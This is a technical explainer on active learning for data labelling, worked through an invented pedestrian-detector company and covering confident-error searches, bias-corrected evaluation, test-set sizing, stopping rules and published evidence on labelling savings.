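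average reward so far + √(2 · ln N / n)

The reward is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for the label's cost. N is the total number of labels so far, and n is the number in that group. The second term favours groups that people have barely examined. Suppose labelling is free, and people have found two errors in 20 frames of roadside bins and none in five frames of underpasses. The bins score 0.67 and the underpasses 1.13, so an underpass frame is labelled next. In the full method, older results count for less as a group runs out of cases.

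The search was also tested on photographs of cats and dogs, using a classifier trained on data in which all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. It returned more often to a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs than to a group of white cats, which the training data had covered. It did better than random selection, selection by uncertainty, and selection of the photographs least like the training data.

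The method assumes that confident errors occur in clusters. This was likely in these tests because the researchers created most of the gaps by removing whole groups from the training data. The tests also allowed labels for 20% of the confident cases. If the invented detector confidently classified 150,000 frames as empty, labeling 20% of them would take 30,000 labels, or 15 rounds. The company would have to restrict the search to rainy nights or another dangerous condition.

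**Separate novelty detectors** flag inputs unlike the training data, regardless of the main model's confidence. One type is trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and flags new images that it rebuilds badly. Developers need to choose the detector separately from the uncertainty score, because a method that works well for novelty detection may work poorly for active learning, or the reverse. When Paplhám and colleagues ranked methods for both purposes, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.35 on CIFAR-10 images and had a median of −0.21 across a suite of other image datasets.

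A novelty detector can still have the same weakness as the main model if it uses the same features. It is also hard to test because, as the National Academies committee points out, developers usually want to train on the novel inputs they collect, which makes those inputs no longer novel. The committee suggests withholding some known types of object from training and checking whether the detector flags them. The invented company could withhold wheelchair users, then people with prams, and so on. By varying how many types it includes in training, it could estimate how quickly the detector improves. But this estimate assumes that future novelties will resemble the withheld ones, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

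**Incident reports** can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for, but only if someone notices them. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit-card fraud, which customers eventually report, with hate speech that a filter misses, which nobody may ever notice. Similarly, a collision leads to a report, but there may be no record if the detector misses a person who steps back onto the kerb in time. The company should treat each report as a sample from a larger group of errors and search the pool for similar frames. A lack of reports is weak evidence that the detector is working, and waiting for reports means accepting some harm first.

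**Coverage checks** compare the labelled data with a list of scenarios that people wrote without consulting the model. Each scenario gets a minimum number of random test frames, however confident the detector is. If the company labels 150 random frames of a scenario and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate there is below about 2%. The list may have gaps. The National Academies committee suggests having several teams write requirements independently, since good agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid. Even so, all the teams may overlook the same hazard.

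The hypothetical company could start with random audits and coverage checks, which need no new tools, and add a paid search for the most dangerous faults. It can judge the other methods by how many of the model's confident errors found in the audit they would also have caught.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A random audit finds low-scoring errors that people can label easily | Confident errors | Search for similar examples and set a minimum number of labels for them |
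| The score flags most false alarms but few missed pedestrians | The score does not suit the more dangerous fault | Test other scores on that fault and audit it separately |
| Ensemble members make nearly all the same mistakes | The members are too alike | Vary their training data or design, and rely less on disagreement |
| A scenario receives no labels for several rounds | The model is either reliable there or confidently wrong | Label about 150 random frames of it |
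| Many guided examples stay hard after training | Wrong labels, ambiguity or a limit of the model | Have experts review them, and set aside those the model cannot learn |
| Annotators disagree more on guided batches than on random ones | Noisy labels on uncertain examples | Get second opinions and clarify the instructions |
| The novelty detector misses types of object withheld from training | Its features leave out what makes them different | Add data that vary in that way, or use a detector with different features |
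| An incident involves a case with a low uncertainty score | A gap that guided selection cannot find | Search the pool for similar cases and add the scenario to the list |

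## Retraining and testing whether the new data helped

Once a batch has labels, developers retrain the model on the old and new examples together. Training only on the new batch would be faster, but the network could lose much of what it learned from earlier data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) note in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that retraining on the full dataset reduces this risk. In the invented example, the guided batch raises the share of rainy-night frames in the training set from 1% to about 5.5%. The company then has to test whether the detector has improved, and it can't use the batch for that.

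### Why a guided batch is a poor test set

Suppose the company measures its current detector on the guided batch before retraining. Half the frames come from rainy nights, where the error rate is 20%, and half from other conditions, where it is 2%, so the error rate on the batch is 11%, about five times the true overall rate of 2.18%. (By coincidence, 11% is also the error rate the company expects on rainy nights after retraining.) After retraining, the error rate on the same frames is misleadingly low, because the detector has already learned their labels.

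The company can correct the first figure by weighting each frame. The weight is the condition's share of the pool divided by its share of the batch, which is 1%/50% = 0.02 for rainy nights and 99%/50% = 1.98 for everything else:

0.5 × 0.02 × 20% + 0.5 × 1.98 × 2% = 2.18%

This estimate depends almost entirely on the 1,000 frames from other conditions, so it is less precise than one would expect from the size of the batch. Its standard error is 0.44 percentage points, about the same as for 1,100 random frames.

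The calculation also assumes that the frames are a random sample within each condition, but the company selected most of them for their high uncertainty. If the detector gets the selected frames wrong twice as often as typical frames from the same condition, the weighted estimate is 4.36%, double the true rate.

### Weighting each example by its chance of selection

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give a correction that works for individual examples. Suppose developers draw M examples from a pool of N, one at a time and without putting any back. Let Lₘ be the loss on the example drawn in position m (1 for an error and 0 for a right answer), and let qₘ be the probability that it had of being drawn at that point. Then:

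estimated error = (1/M) · Σ vₘ · Lₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1]

The fraction 1/((N − m + 1) · qₘ) is the chance the example would have had in a uniform draw divided by the chance it actually had. Examples that were more likely to be drawn get smaller weights. If every draw is uniform, all the weights are 1. They are also all 1 if developers label the whole pool, because that leaves nothing to correct.

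In the invented example, suppose each draw has a 50% chance of coming from rainy nights, and the frame is then picked at random within the chosen condition. A rainy-night frame drawn first gets a weight of about 0.03. One drawn last gets about 0.01, because half the rainy-night frames are gone from the pool by then and each remaining one is more likely to be picked. The average is 0.02, as in the simple calculation.

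The correction is unbiased only under certain conditions:

- Every unlabelled example must have some chance of selection at every draw.
- Developers must know that chance, so they have to save it when they make the selection.
- The model being tested must not have trained on the examples.

Taking the top of a ranked list violates the first condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into probabilities, or choosing uniformly at random with a small probability ε and taking the top example otherwise. Drawing in proportion to score also works, provided no score is zero. But examples that were unlikely to be drawn get large weights. With an ε of 0.1, a low-scoring frame drawn early has a weight of almost ten, so a single confident error can noticeably change the estimate.

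If the selection method can never pick some examples, the estimate leaves out their errors. Suppose 200 frames in the invented pool show people lying in the road, the detector misses all of them, and the method can never select those frames. The corrected estimate then averages 2.08% instead of 2.18%, and the batch contains no evidence of the shortfall.

The third condition means that the weighted batch measures the detector before it trains on the new labels. This still provides a check on the old model without extra labelling. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend the weights for developers who deliberately choose which test examples to label. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the weighted estimate was unbiased and less variable than the unweighted one. It was much noisier in a toy regression problem, where the selection method was poor.

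### Why the weights may not help training

The same weights can also be used during training, so that the model minimises its error on the whole pool instead of on an unusual selection. This worked well for linear regression, because a straight line has to fit all the data at once and unusual points pull it away from the typical ones. With neural networks, the weights made no difference or made the results slightly worse, even though they removed the bias from the training loss.

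Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Selected examples are harder than typical ones, which makes the loss too high. The two biases partly cancel out, so correcting only the selection bias leaves nothing to offset the overfitting bias. Linear regression hardly overfits, so correcting the selection bias removes most of its total bias.

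Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation on a type of neural network that overfits very little. If the explanation were right, the weights should have helped this network, but they didn't. Murray and colleagues instead propose an explanation based on how error splits into bias and variance. The cause is unsettled, but neither team found that the weights improved a neural network.

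Another, simpler reason to leave the weights out when training a safety-critical component is that they would cancel out the extra rainy-night frames the company paid for. With a weight of 0.02 each, the 1,000 rainy-night frames in the guided batch would count as much as 20 ordinary frames, which is how many rainy-night frames a random batch would have supplied.

### Setting up a fair test

The company should set aside its test data before the first round and never select training data from it. A random test set of 10,000 frames would cost as much to label as five rounds, but the company can reuse it in every later round. The company should split the data by drive, not by frame, to keep near-copies of test frames out of the training set.

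A random test set is good at revealing harm in common conditions but can easily miss improvement in rare ones. If the error rate on rainy nights falls from 20% to 11% and nothing else changes, the expected number of errors among the 10,000 frames falls from 218 to 209. Chance alone can easily move the count by 15. Each hazardous condition therefore needs its own test set. On 400 rainy-night frames, the same improvement would reduce the errors from about 80 to 44.

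**The random baseline** shows whether the selection helped or the gain came only from having more labels. The company trains another detector with the same settings on the same starting set plus a random batch. The two batches must cost the same to label, even if that means they differ in size. If guided frames take annotators twice as long, the baseline should get two random frames for every guided one.

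Comparing selection methods can use up the labels that active learning was meant to save. *BioDCASE* (2026), which reports on an active learning challenge for animal sound recordings, describes this as a "validation paradox" identified by Lüth and colleagues. Developers also can't undo a selection once they have paid for the labels. *BioDCASE* suggests that future challenges freeze each entrant's complete method and test it on data from new sources.

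The invented company could similarly hide most of its 20,000 existing labels, replay several rounds with each method, and commit to the best one before paying for new labels. The replay needs only computing time, but it tests the methods at an earlier stage of training, when a different one may work best. The company should therefore also run one real comparison with a random batch. It can add those labels to the training set afterwards.

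Several random seeds are necessary because two training runs on identical data can give different results. *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives* (2026) set aside a random tenth of each dataset as a fixed test set, started with 1% of the remaining data, and added 1% per round. It repeated the whole process with five random seeds and compared the results with random sampling, using two types of model. Repeating the process shows how much the results depend on the starting set. A company can't afford to repeat a labelling campaign five times, but it can at least retrain each detector five times from different random weights. If the guided detectors' error rates overlap heavily with the baseline's, the company has no good evidence that the selection helped.

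The measured benefit of the new data also depends on the choice of error measure. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) studied models that predict energies and forces in groups of atoms. Active learning's advantage over random selection was larger in root-mean-square error, which emphasises large mistakes, than in mean absolute error. This is consistent with active learning mainly reducing the worst errors. For example, if a distance estimator has errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 metres and retraining reduces the last to 5, the mean absolute error falls by 33% and the root-mean-square error by 42%. Developers should choose the measure before they see the results.

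**A check for conditions that got worse** works best when it compares the old and new detectors on the same frames. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that retraining raises the error rate outside rainy nights from 2% to 2.2%. On the 9,900 such frames in the random test set, errors rise from 198 to 218, which could be chance. But the comparison may show that the new detector got 40 frames wrong that the old one got right, and fixed 20 of the old one's errors. A split that uneven is unlikely to be chance, and data scientists can look at the 40 frames for a common cause. If the company tests 30 conditions at the usual 5% significance threshold, one or two will appear to have changed even if nothing did, so it should retest suspicious ones on fresh frames.

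Each time developers use test results to adjust training or data selection, they fit the detector a little more closely to the test set. They should make these decisions using a separate validation set and keep some test data unused until the end.

### Who should gather the verification data

The National Academies committee wants a separate team to handle verification and validation. That team would write its own test data requirements for each learned component, and a separate data management team would collect the data. This separation matters more than usual with guided selection. If the people who forgot about pedestrians in wheelchairs when they chose the training data also choose the test data, they may leave out the same pedestrians again, and the error rate may look excellent even if the model fails to detect them.

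The verification team measures error rates and calibration within each scenario. Calibration needs comparatively little data, according to the committee, but the data should match real use as closely as possible. The team also checks for shortcuts by altering parts of the input that shouldn't matter, such as the background. In the invented example, if many of the new rainy-night frames came from shopping streets, the detector could learn to associate lit windows with pedestrians. Darkening the windows in some test images would reveal this.

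A separate verification team costs more because it has to send out its own cars. The company could save money by having the two teams share vehicles and annotators, but the verification team should still choose the routes and keep its frames away from the training team.

### How many test frames a safety claim needs

If a detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the chance that it misses none in n independent frames with a pedestrian is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, the company needs n large enough for a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% to pass no more than 5% of the time:

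0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

The company therefore needs about 3,000 independent rainy-night frames with no misses. The random test set of 10,000 has only about 100 rainy-night frames. Even if all of them contained a pedestrian and the detector found every one, the company could claim only that the miss rate was below about 3%. A random sample would need about 300,000 frames to include 3,000 from rainy nights, which is more than the whole pool, so the company has to go out and record rainy-night frames.

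The 3,000 frames need to be independent, which makes them harder to collect. With the earlier limit of 20 frames per drive, 3,000 frames would come from 150 drives. Frames from the same drive share the same rain, streets and camera, so misses tend to occur together. If the correlation between frames in a drive is 0.1, the 3,000 frames carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. To match 3,000 independent frames, the company would need about 8,700 frames from 435 drives, which would take roughly a year at the eight drives a week assumed earlier. Taking fewer frames from each of more drives would use the annotators' time better.

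One miss raises the requirement from 3,000 independent frames to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. The company has to decide in advance how many frames it will test and how many misses it will accept. If it keeps adding frames until the detector passes, it can no longer claim 95% confidence. A detector also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of no misses in 3,000 frames. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

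Smaller test sets are enough while the error rate is still high. The data specification for the next round requires 400 test frames and a rainy-night error rate of 9% or lower. If the frames are independent, the company can be 95% confident that it has met the target if it finds no more than 26 errors (6.5%). If it finds 36 (9%), the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

Adding more frames from the wrong places does not make a test set representative. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes the integrity of evidence, which includes its statistical precision, from its validity, which includes whether the relevant evidence is complete. Three thousand frames from one well-lit town could give a precise figure that poorly predicts performance on unlit country roads.

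### When to stop

*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) proposes stopping when the expected improvement is no longer worth the cost of the labels. Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, express the total cost as:

cost = (1 − a) · m · n + j · l

Here a is the model's accuracy, m the cost of a mistake, n the number of predictions over the model's lifetime, j the number of labels and l the price of a label. They apply it to a model that reads 336,000 mammograms in a year, with an average cost of $10,742 per mistake and $13.60 per label. One extra percentage point of accuracy is worth about $36 million, or 2.7 million labels. For an advertiser who makes 2,000 predictions, with mistakes at $20 and labels at $1, a percentage point is worth 400 labels, so the advertiser should stop collecting labels much sooner.

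Developers don't know how much accuracy the next batch will add, so they need a practical rule. The main options are:

| Rule | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The learning curve is flat | Error rates in each condition over several rounds | The curve can flatten at an unsafe error rate |
| The safety target is met | Enough independent test frames from each hazardous condition | More data may never be enough to meet it |
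| The budget is spent | A record of spending | Unrelated to how good the model is |
| Little uncertainty remains | Only the model's scores | Misses confident errors |

The decision to stop labelling should be separate from the decision to release the detector. A flat curve or an exhausted budget is a good reason to stop buying labels, but only meeting the safety target can justify release. In the invented example, if the rainy-night error rate stays at 8% for three rounds, the company should stop labelling rainy-night frames and look for another way to reduce the errors.

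Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 stopping rules on nine datasets, with 30 random splits of each. None of the rules needs a labelled validation set. One of the best, "stabilizing predictions", runs the latest few models on a fixed set of unlabelled examples and stops when their average agreement reaches a kappa of 0.99. With support vector machines, a type of simple classifier, it reliably stopped near the point where accuracy levelled off, but with small neural networks it failed to stop on one dataset.

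This rule needs care when the dangerous condition is rare. If pedestrians appear in half the frames, two models can have a kappa of 0.99 and still disagree on 0.5% of all frames. Those disagreements could all be on rainy nights, in which case the models would disagree on half of all rainy-night frames. The company should calculate agreement separately for each condition. Agreement also doesn't mean the answers are right, since a model can make the same mistake in every round.

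The rules based on an uncertainty threshold were less reliable. One, which stops when the highest entropy in the pool falls below 0.01, was triggered in only 11% of runs. Another, which stops when the uncertainty of newly selected examples levels off, was triggered in 22%.

A stopping rule based on remaining uncertainty can be misleading even if it stops on time. Selection removes the most uncertain examples from the pool, so the average uncertainty falls even if the model learns nothing. Suppose 2,000 frames in the invented pool score 0.6 and the rest score 0.05. Removing those 2,000 lowers the average by about 10% before any retraining. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues ended their experiments with 500 examples still in the pool, partly to keep this effect from triggering the rules.

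A model's remaining uncertainty also doesn't reveal its confident errors, so the final decision has to rest on something other than the model's scores. Engineers use a similar safeguard when they search for new designs with active learning. In *Data-efficient Bayesian-guided design selection from large candidate sets*, Danesh and Wessels (2026) trained a model on fewer than 0.5% of 50,000 candidate structures and used it to draw up a shortlist. They then ran the full physical simulation on the shortlisted structures to choose the final design.

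### Reusing the data for a successor model

Labelled data often outlast the model used to choose them. The hypothetical company may replace its detector every year or two but keep its labelled frames for much longer. Those frames were chosen to address the old detector's weaknesses, and the new one may have different weaknesses.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether data selected by one model helps train another. They used a support vector machine and two types of neural network. Each model selected training data by uncertainty from four text classification datasets, and the others then trained on its selections. With a fifth of the pool labelled, models trained on another model's selections did better than those trained on random data in only 10 of 24 cases. For example, one of the networks classified 67.2% of film reviews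 correctly after training on random data, but 65.1% after training on data chosen by the support vector machine. The results were better for finding names in text, where training on another model's selections beat training on random data by 0.4 to 1.1 points in all four cases.

Later tests are more encouraging, at least for models that resemble each other. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested 72 transfers among three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, repeating each with 20 different starting sets. Over the whole learning curve, the transferred data performed significantly better than random selection in 40 cases, significantly worse in 17 and not clearly differently in 15. Leaving out the first 500 labels changed the counts to 56, 5 and 11.

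Whether transfer helped depended heavily on the selection method. Over the whole curve, BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity, helped in 20 of its 24 transfers and hurt in two. Selecting by entropy helped in 10 and hurt in 11, although it caught up in later rounds. Transfer tended to work better when the two models would choose similar examples in a similar order, and how similar their choices were depended more on the method than on the models. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BADGE samples along the whole decision boundary in each round, while entropy concentrates on small patches that differ from model to model.

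How much the new data helps also depends on the task. In *An Active Learning Framework for Inclusive Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), actively chosen data raised another model's success rate at writing counter-narratives from 85.8% to 89.3%. It helped less with rewriting offensive text, which the models already did very well.

Developers can also plan for using one model to choose training data for another. In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) use a small network to choose data for a much wider one with the same design. They scale the initial weights, learning rates and assumptions behind the uncertainty estimate so that both networks behave alike. On handwritten digits, the large network's final accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower than when it was used to choose the data itself. The two networks' rankings of the pool had an average correlation of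 0.75, compared with 0.07 under standard scaling. On news articles, selection with the small network took about a third of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.14 points. These results apply to networks that differ only in width, so they don't show that data chosen for one design will suit another.

The hypothetical company can reduce the risk by choosing part of each batch by condition, such as rain or darkness, and part at random. A new detector will probably also need examples of these conditions because they are properties of the frame, while a high uncertainty score may reflect a quirk of the old detector. Before relying on the old data, the company should test the new detector in every condition and use it to score the pool again. The random test set remains valid for any new detector that has not trained on it, as long as the roads and cameras have not changed much.

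### Records for an assessor

An independent assessor must be able to check how the company chose its data. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, the industry had not agreed as of 2023 on which methods are sufficient for evaluating a learned component in a safety-critical system. An assessor may therefore want to repeat the company's analysis or try a different one, and would need more than a final error rate to do so.

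The acquisition function is easy to leave out of these records. Afdideh and colleagues classify active learning as a change to the data pipeline, which alters the training examples without directly changing the model's parameters. Two detectors with identical code and training settings could behave differently because one version of the acquisition function tended to select rainy nights and another tended to select reflections. The company should number each version and record which one selected each batch.

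| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Version of the acquisition function, including its harm weights and random share | Explains why the training data have their particular mix |
| Version of the scoring model, a list of the examples in the pool and the random seed | Allows an assessor to repeat the selection |
| Each example's probability of selection | Makes it possible to correct for selection bias |
| Origin of the test data and the team that gathered them | Shows whether the test was independent |
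| Every use of the test set | Shows whether developers could have tuned the detector to it |
| Results for all conditions and seeds, including those that got worse | Prevents selective reporting |
| The stopping rule and the date on which the company wrote it | Shows that nobody chose the rule to fit the results |

Once the company retrains the detector and removes the batch from the pool, it can recalculate the selection probabilities only if it saved the old model and pool.

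Good records also matter once a product is on the market. Afdideh and colleagues note that the EU AI Act attaches consequences to a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, and that the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers specify some model changes in advance. Audits have found that submissions to the agency often omit technical details needed to evaluate such changes.

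After changing the acquisition function, a team should check again how well the training data cover the operating domain, because the new version may stop selecting data from a condition that the old version covered.

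## How much labelling the method saves compared with random selection

Researchers usually express the saving as a ratio. For a given error rate ε:

data efficiency(ε) = labels needed with random selection / labels needed with active learning

A ratio of 3 means that active learning reached the same error rate as random selection with a third of the labels. The ratio depends on which error rate the researchers pick, and calculating it requires a random baseline. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) calls the absence of this baseline "a critical flaw". According to *The Speed-up Factor* (2026), 241 of 306 papers that tested selection methods compared them with random selection.

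### From handwritten digits to harder tests

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) reported an early success with neural networks in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. They trained a small network with Monte Carlo dropout to recognise handwritten digits, starting with 20 labelled images and selecting ten more to label in each of 100 rounds. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Selection method | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error |
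|---|---|---|
| Variation ratios (least confidence, averaged over dropout passes) | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation of the passes | 230 | 695 |
| Random | 255 | 835 |

Random selection needed 2.1 times as many labelled images as the best method to reach 10% error and 2.8 times as many to reach 5%, so the method saved proportionally more at the stricter target. These figures exclude the 100 labelled images that the team used to tune the network. Including them for both methods lowers the 5% figure to 2.4.

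The ranking did not hold on a second task, distinguishing skin cancers from harmless marks. Variation ratios gave every image in the pool the same score, so it could not guide selection. BALD improved the model faster than random selection and found more of the cancers in each round. But the results differed greatly between two test sets of 200 images, so a test of that size is weak evidence.

Handwritten digits are an easy case, with little noise and equally common classes. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) ran a much tougher comparison in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*. They tested entropy, BALD, core-set selection and BADGE on five image datasets, with three label budgets and three random seeds, using ResNet-18, a standard network. Before the first round, they tuned a few training settings, such as the learning rate.

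In one study, tuning alone raised accuracy about as much as having five times the labels. The tuned network reached roughly 44% accuracy with 200 labels, while an earlier study had needed 1,000 to do the same. Its random baseline also beat the accuracy that earlier papers had reported for active learning on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A developer with a badly tuned model may therefore gain more from a few days of tuning than from any selection method.

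Selection still helped after tuning, especially on datasets with rare classes. BADGE matched or beat random selection in every setting. Other methods were less dependable. On traffic-camera images that the team held back until it had fixed all its choices, entropy did worse than random selection with one training method, and BALD did worse with another.

### What pretraining changes

In the same tests, networks pretrained on unlabelled images were more accurate than networks trained from scratch but gained less from active learning, because pretraining had already given them much of what they would have learned from the extra labels.

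*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) tested active learning on a version of CIFAR-10 with noisy labels and rare classes, collecting labels for 20% of the data. Active learning that also used a pretrained model's predictions did far better than classic active learning. On balanced test data, though, it did only about as well as the pretrained model's predictions without active learning.

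Results on one dataset also don't reliably predict results on another. In *MedCAL-Bench*, which covers only the first batch, TypiClust was the best method on one medical imaging task, averaging 90.52 against 88.95 for random selection, but the worst on another, at 76.92 against 79.45. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that random selection is also hard to improve on for preference data. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* notes that the failures it reviews came from methods that used a single criterion, while the largest gains came from combining uncertainty with diversity.

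Some papers report labelling savings without measuring them against random selection. Ng and colleagues report cutting manual labelling by more than 65% by having their hazard detector label that share of the training examples itself, with performance close to that of a model trained only on human labels. People labelled the rest, and the result might have been nearly as good if they had labelled a random selection of the same size instead. *An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction* (2026) likewise compares active learning with standard training, and finds an average loss of 0.042 in F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Such comparisons can show that a developer could have stopped labelling early, but not whether the method's choice of examples helped.

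### The Federal Reserve study

*LLM on a Budget*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper by Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), reports much larger savings over random selection. The researchers wanted small, fast classifiers that could do the work of a large language model. One dataset had 125,179 public comments, sorted into five types of commenter. The other had 12,288 news headlines, sorted by whether they implied rising, falling or flat economic output. The language model Gemma 3 27B supplied all the labels.

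The selection method draws a text at random and accepts it with probability 1 − p, where p is the small model's confidence in its most likely label. A text with 60% confidence has a 40% chance of being accepted. This saves computing time because the method never has to score the whole pool. With a random forest, it accepted about 36% of the comments it drew, so it scored about 70 comments to fill a batch of 25.

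The table shows the results for the public comments, with a budget of 6,275 labels.

| Small model | Target | Labels with active learning | Labels with random selection | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 90% accuracy | 875 | 2,075 | 58% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 90% accuracy | 2,250 | More than 6,275 | At least 64% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 90% accuracy | 1,825 | More than 6,275 | At least 71% |
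| Random forest | 80% balanced accuracy | 1,200 | More than 6,275 | At least 81% |
| DistilBERT | Several | | | Typically 10–20% |

The "up to 80%" saving in the paper's summary comes from the random forest and is measured on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. On plain accuracy, the random forest saved almost no labelling.

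The comparison also favours active learning in two ways. The targets are levels that active learning could reach within the budget, whether or not random selection could. The models also ran with default settings, so tuning them might have produced some of the gain, as it did for Lüth and colleagues.

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, is the closest of the five to what many developers would now use, and the method saved the least labelling with it. Its result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs.

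Because the labels came from Gemma, the study measures how few labels a small model needs to learn to imitate a large one. If Gemma misjudges a type of comment, a small model that imitates it well will misjudge it too. The method saves calls to a language model, and the saving may differ with human annotators. Gemma, following a single set of instructions, could well label more consistently than a group of people, and active learning works better with consistent labels.

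### Evidence from driving

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks for a driverless racing car that has to recognise whether the track ahead is straight or turns left or right, and how sharply. One is an ordinary network. The other is a random-set network, which can assign belief to a group of labels, such as "medium or hard left", without dividing that belief between the individual labels. The dataset has 919 labelled images in seven classes.

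In each of three active learning experiments, both networks chose their images by entropy. In the last experiment, with 20 images per class, the random-set network reached about 75% accuracy, 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the ordinary network.

This design does not isolate the effect of selection, because neither network was also trained on randomly chosen images. The random-set network led by 7.6 points even when both had the full training set, so the type of network could explain the whole difference. The random-set network reached almost its full-data accuracy with only 140 images, but this saving may not come from selection. The experiment gave every class the same number of images, and 20 random images per class might have done as well. In practice, nobody could guarantee equal numbers without knowing each image's class before labelling it.

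*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a far larger test of selection at the chipmaker NVIDIA. The team started a road-object detector with 100,000 random images and added 200,000 per round, choosing them by the mutual information of a six-member ensemble. The scores below are weighted mean average precision, which rises as the detector finds more objects and falls as it draws more false boxes. The paper gives one score for each stage.

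| Labelled images | Active learning | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| 500,000 | 70.5 | 68.5 |
| 700,000 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| About 850,000 (all) | 69.0 | 69.0 |

With 300,000 images, active learning did better than training on everything, while needing about 65% less labelling. At 700,000 images, its lead over random selection had almost disappeared because both methods had selected most of the same images. For people, random selection was then slightly ahead, scoring 69.5 to active learning's 69.1.

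Another version could choose images that already had labels, so that difficult ones appeared in training more than once. It reached 73.2 with only 402,000 different images. Repeating difficult images therefore provides some of the benefit of selection without any new labels.

Savings in images can also overstate savings in money. In a separate one-round test, the total number of boxes was 29% higher when images were chosen by mutual information than when they were chosen at random, and 92% higher with the most accurate method. If annotators charge by the box, much of that method's advantage disappears.

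NVIDIA's other trial, which was closer to real use, aimed to improve the detection of people and bicycles at night. The team started with a detector trained on about 850,000 images and used an eight-member ensemble to select 19,000 more from a pool of two million night-time images. Human experts selected another 19,000. The team then trained a detector with each batch three times, holding back a different tenth of the images for testing each time. The table shows the gains in average precision, in percentage points.

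| Test images | Who chose the training batch | People | Bicycles | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From both batches | Experts | 0.74 | 1.36 | 0.62 |
| From both batches | Ensemble | 3.28 | 5.94 | 1.07 |
| From the experts' batch only | Experts | 1.28 | 2.28 | 0.58 |
| From the experts' batch only | Ensemble | 1.35 | 3.18 | 0.28 |

(The paper's text gives the experts' gain for people as 1.1 instead of 0.74.)

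The paper's conclusion that active learning achieved up to four times the improvement of expert selection relies on test images from both batches. The ensemble selected half of those images, so they resembled its training images. On the images selected by experts, active learning was clearly better for bicycles and about equal for people. That test probably favours expert selection, and a random sample of night-time images would have been fairer than either test.

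Even if the ensemble only matched manual selection, it would be useful to a company, because it replaced a slow manual search and the two batches cost about the same to label. But the trial had no randomly selected batch, so it cannot show how much labelling either method saved compared with random selection.

### What predicts a large saving

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, studied 21 datasets using logistic regression, a simple classifier, with 100 random labels to start and a budget of 1,000. Active learning tended to save more labels on datasets where the model could reach a lower error rate with all the data. The correlation between data efficiency and the inverse of that error rate was 0.79, and data efficiency was at least 3 where the error rate was below 10%.

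Their explanation starts from how much a label teaches this kind of model, which is proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the predicted probability of one of the two labels. At the decision boundary, σ is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. At a σ of 0.99 the product is about 0.01, so the label teaches roughly a twenty-fifth as much. Random selection gets the average of σ(1 − σ) over the whole pool. For a well-calibrated model, that average lies between E/2 and E, where E is the error rate that would remain with unlimited data. Dividing 0.25 by these two limits gives:

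1/(4E) < data efficiency < 1/(2E)

If the error E is 2%, random selection should need about 12 to 25 times as many labels as active learning. If E is 20%, it should need only 1.25 to 2.5 times as many. This result holds for logistic regression with symmetrical data and very many labels, so it can't be relied on to give the right figure for a neural network. The digit network of Gal and colleagues got its error below 2%, but random selection needed only 2.8 times as many labels as active learning to reach 5% error.

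**Low label noise** matters because noise limits how low E can go. In the invented example, the pedestrian detector gets 20% of rainy-night frames wrong. The formula predicts a small saving if most of those errors come from smeared lenses and would remain with unlimited data, but a large one if nearly all of them come from a shortage of examples. Today's error rate is the same in both cases, so the company needs a learning curve to tell them apart.

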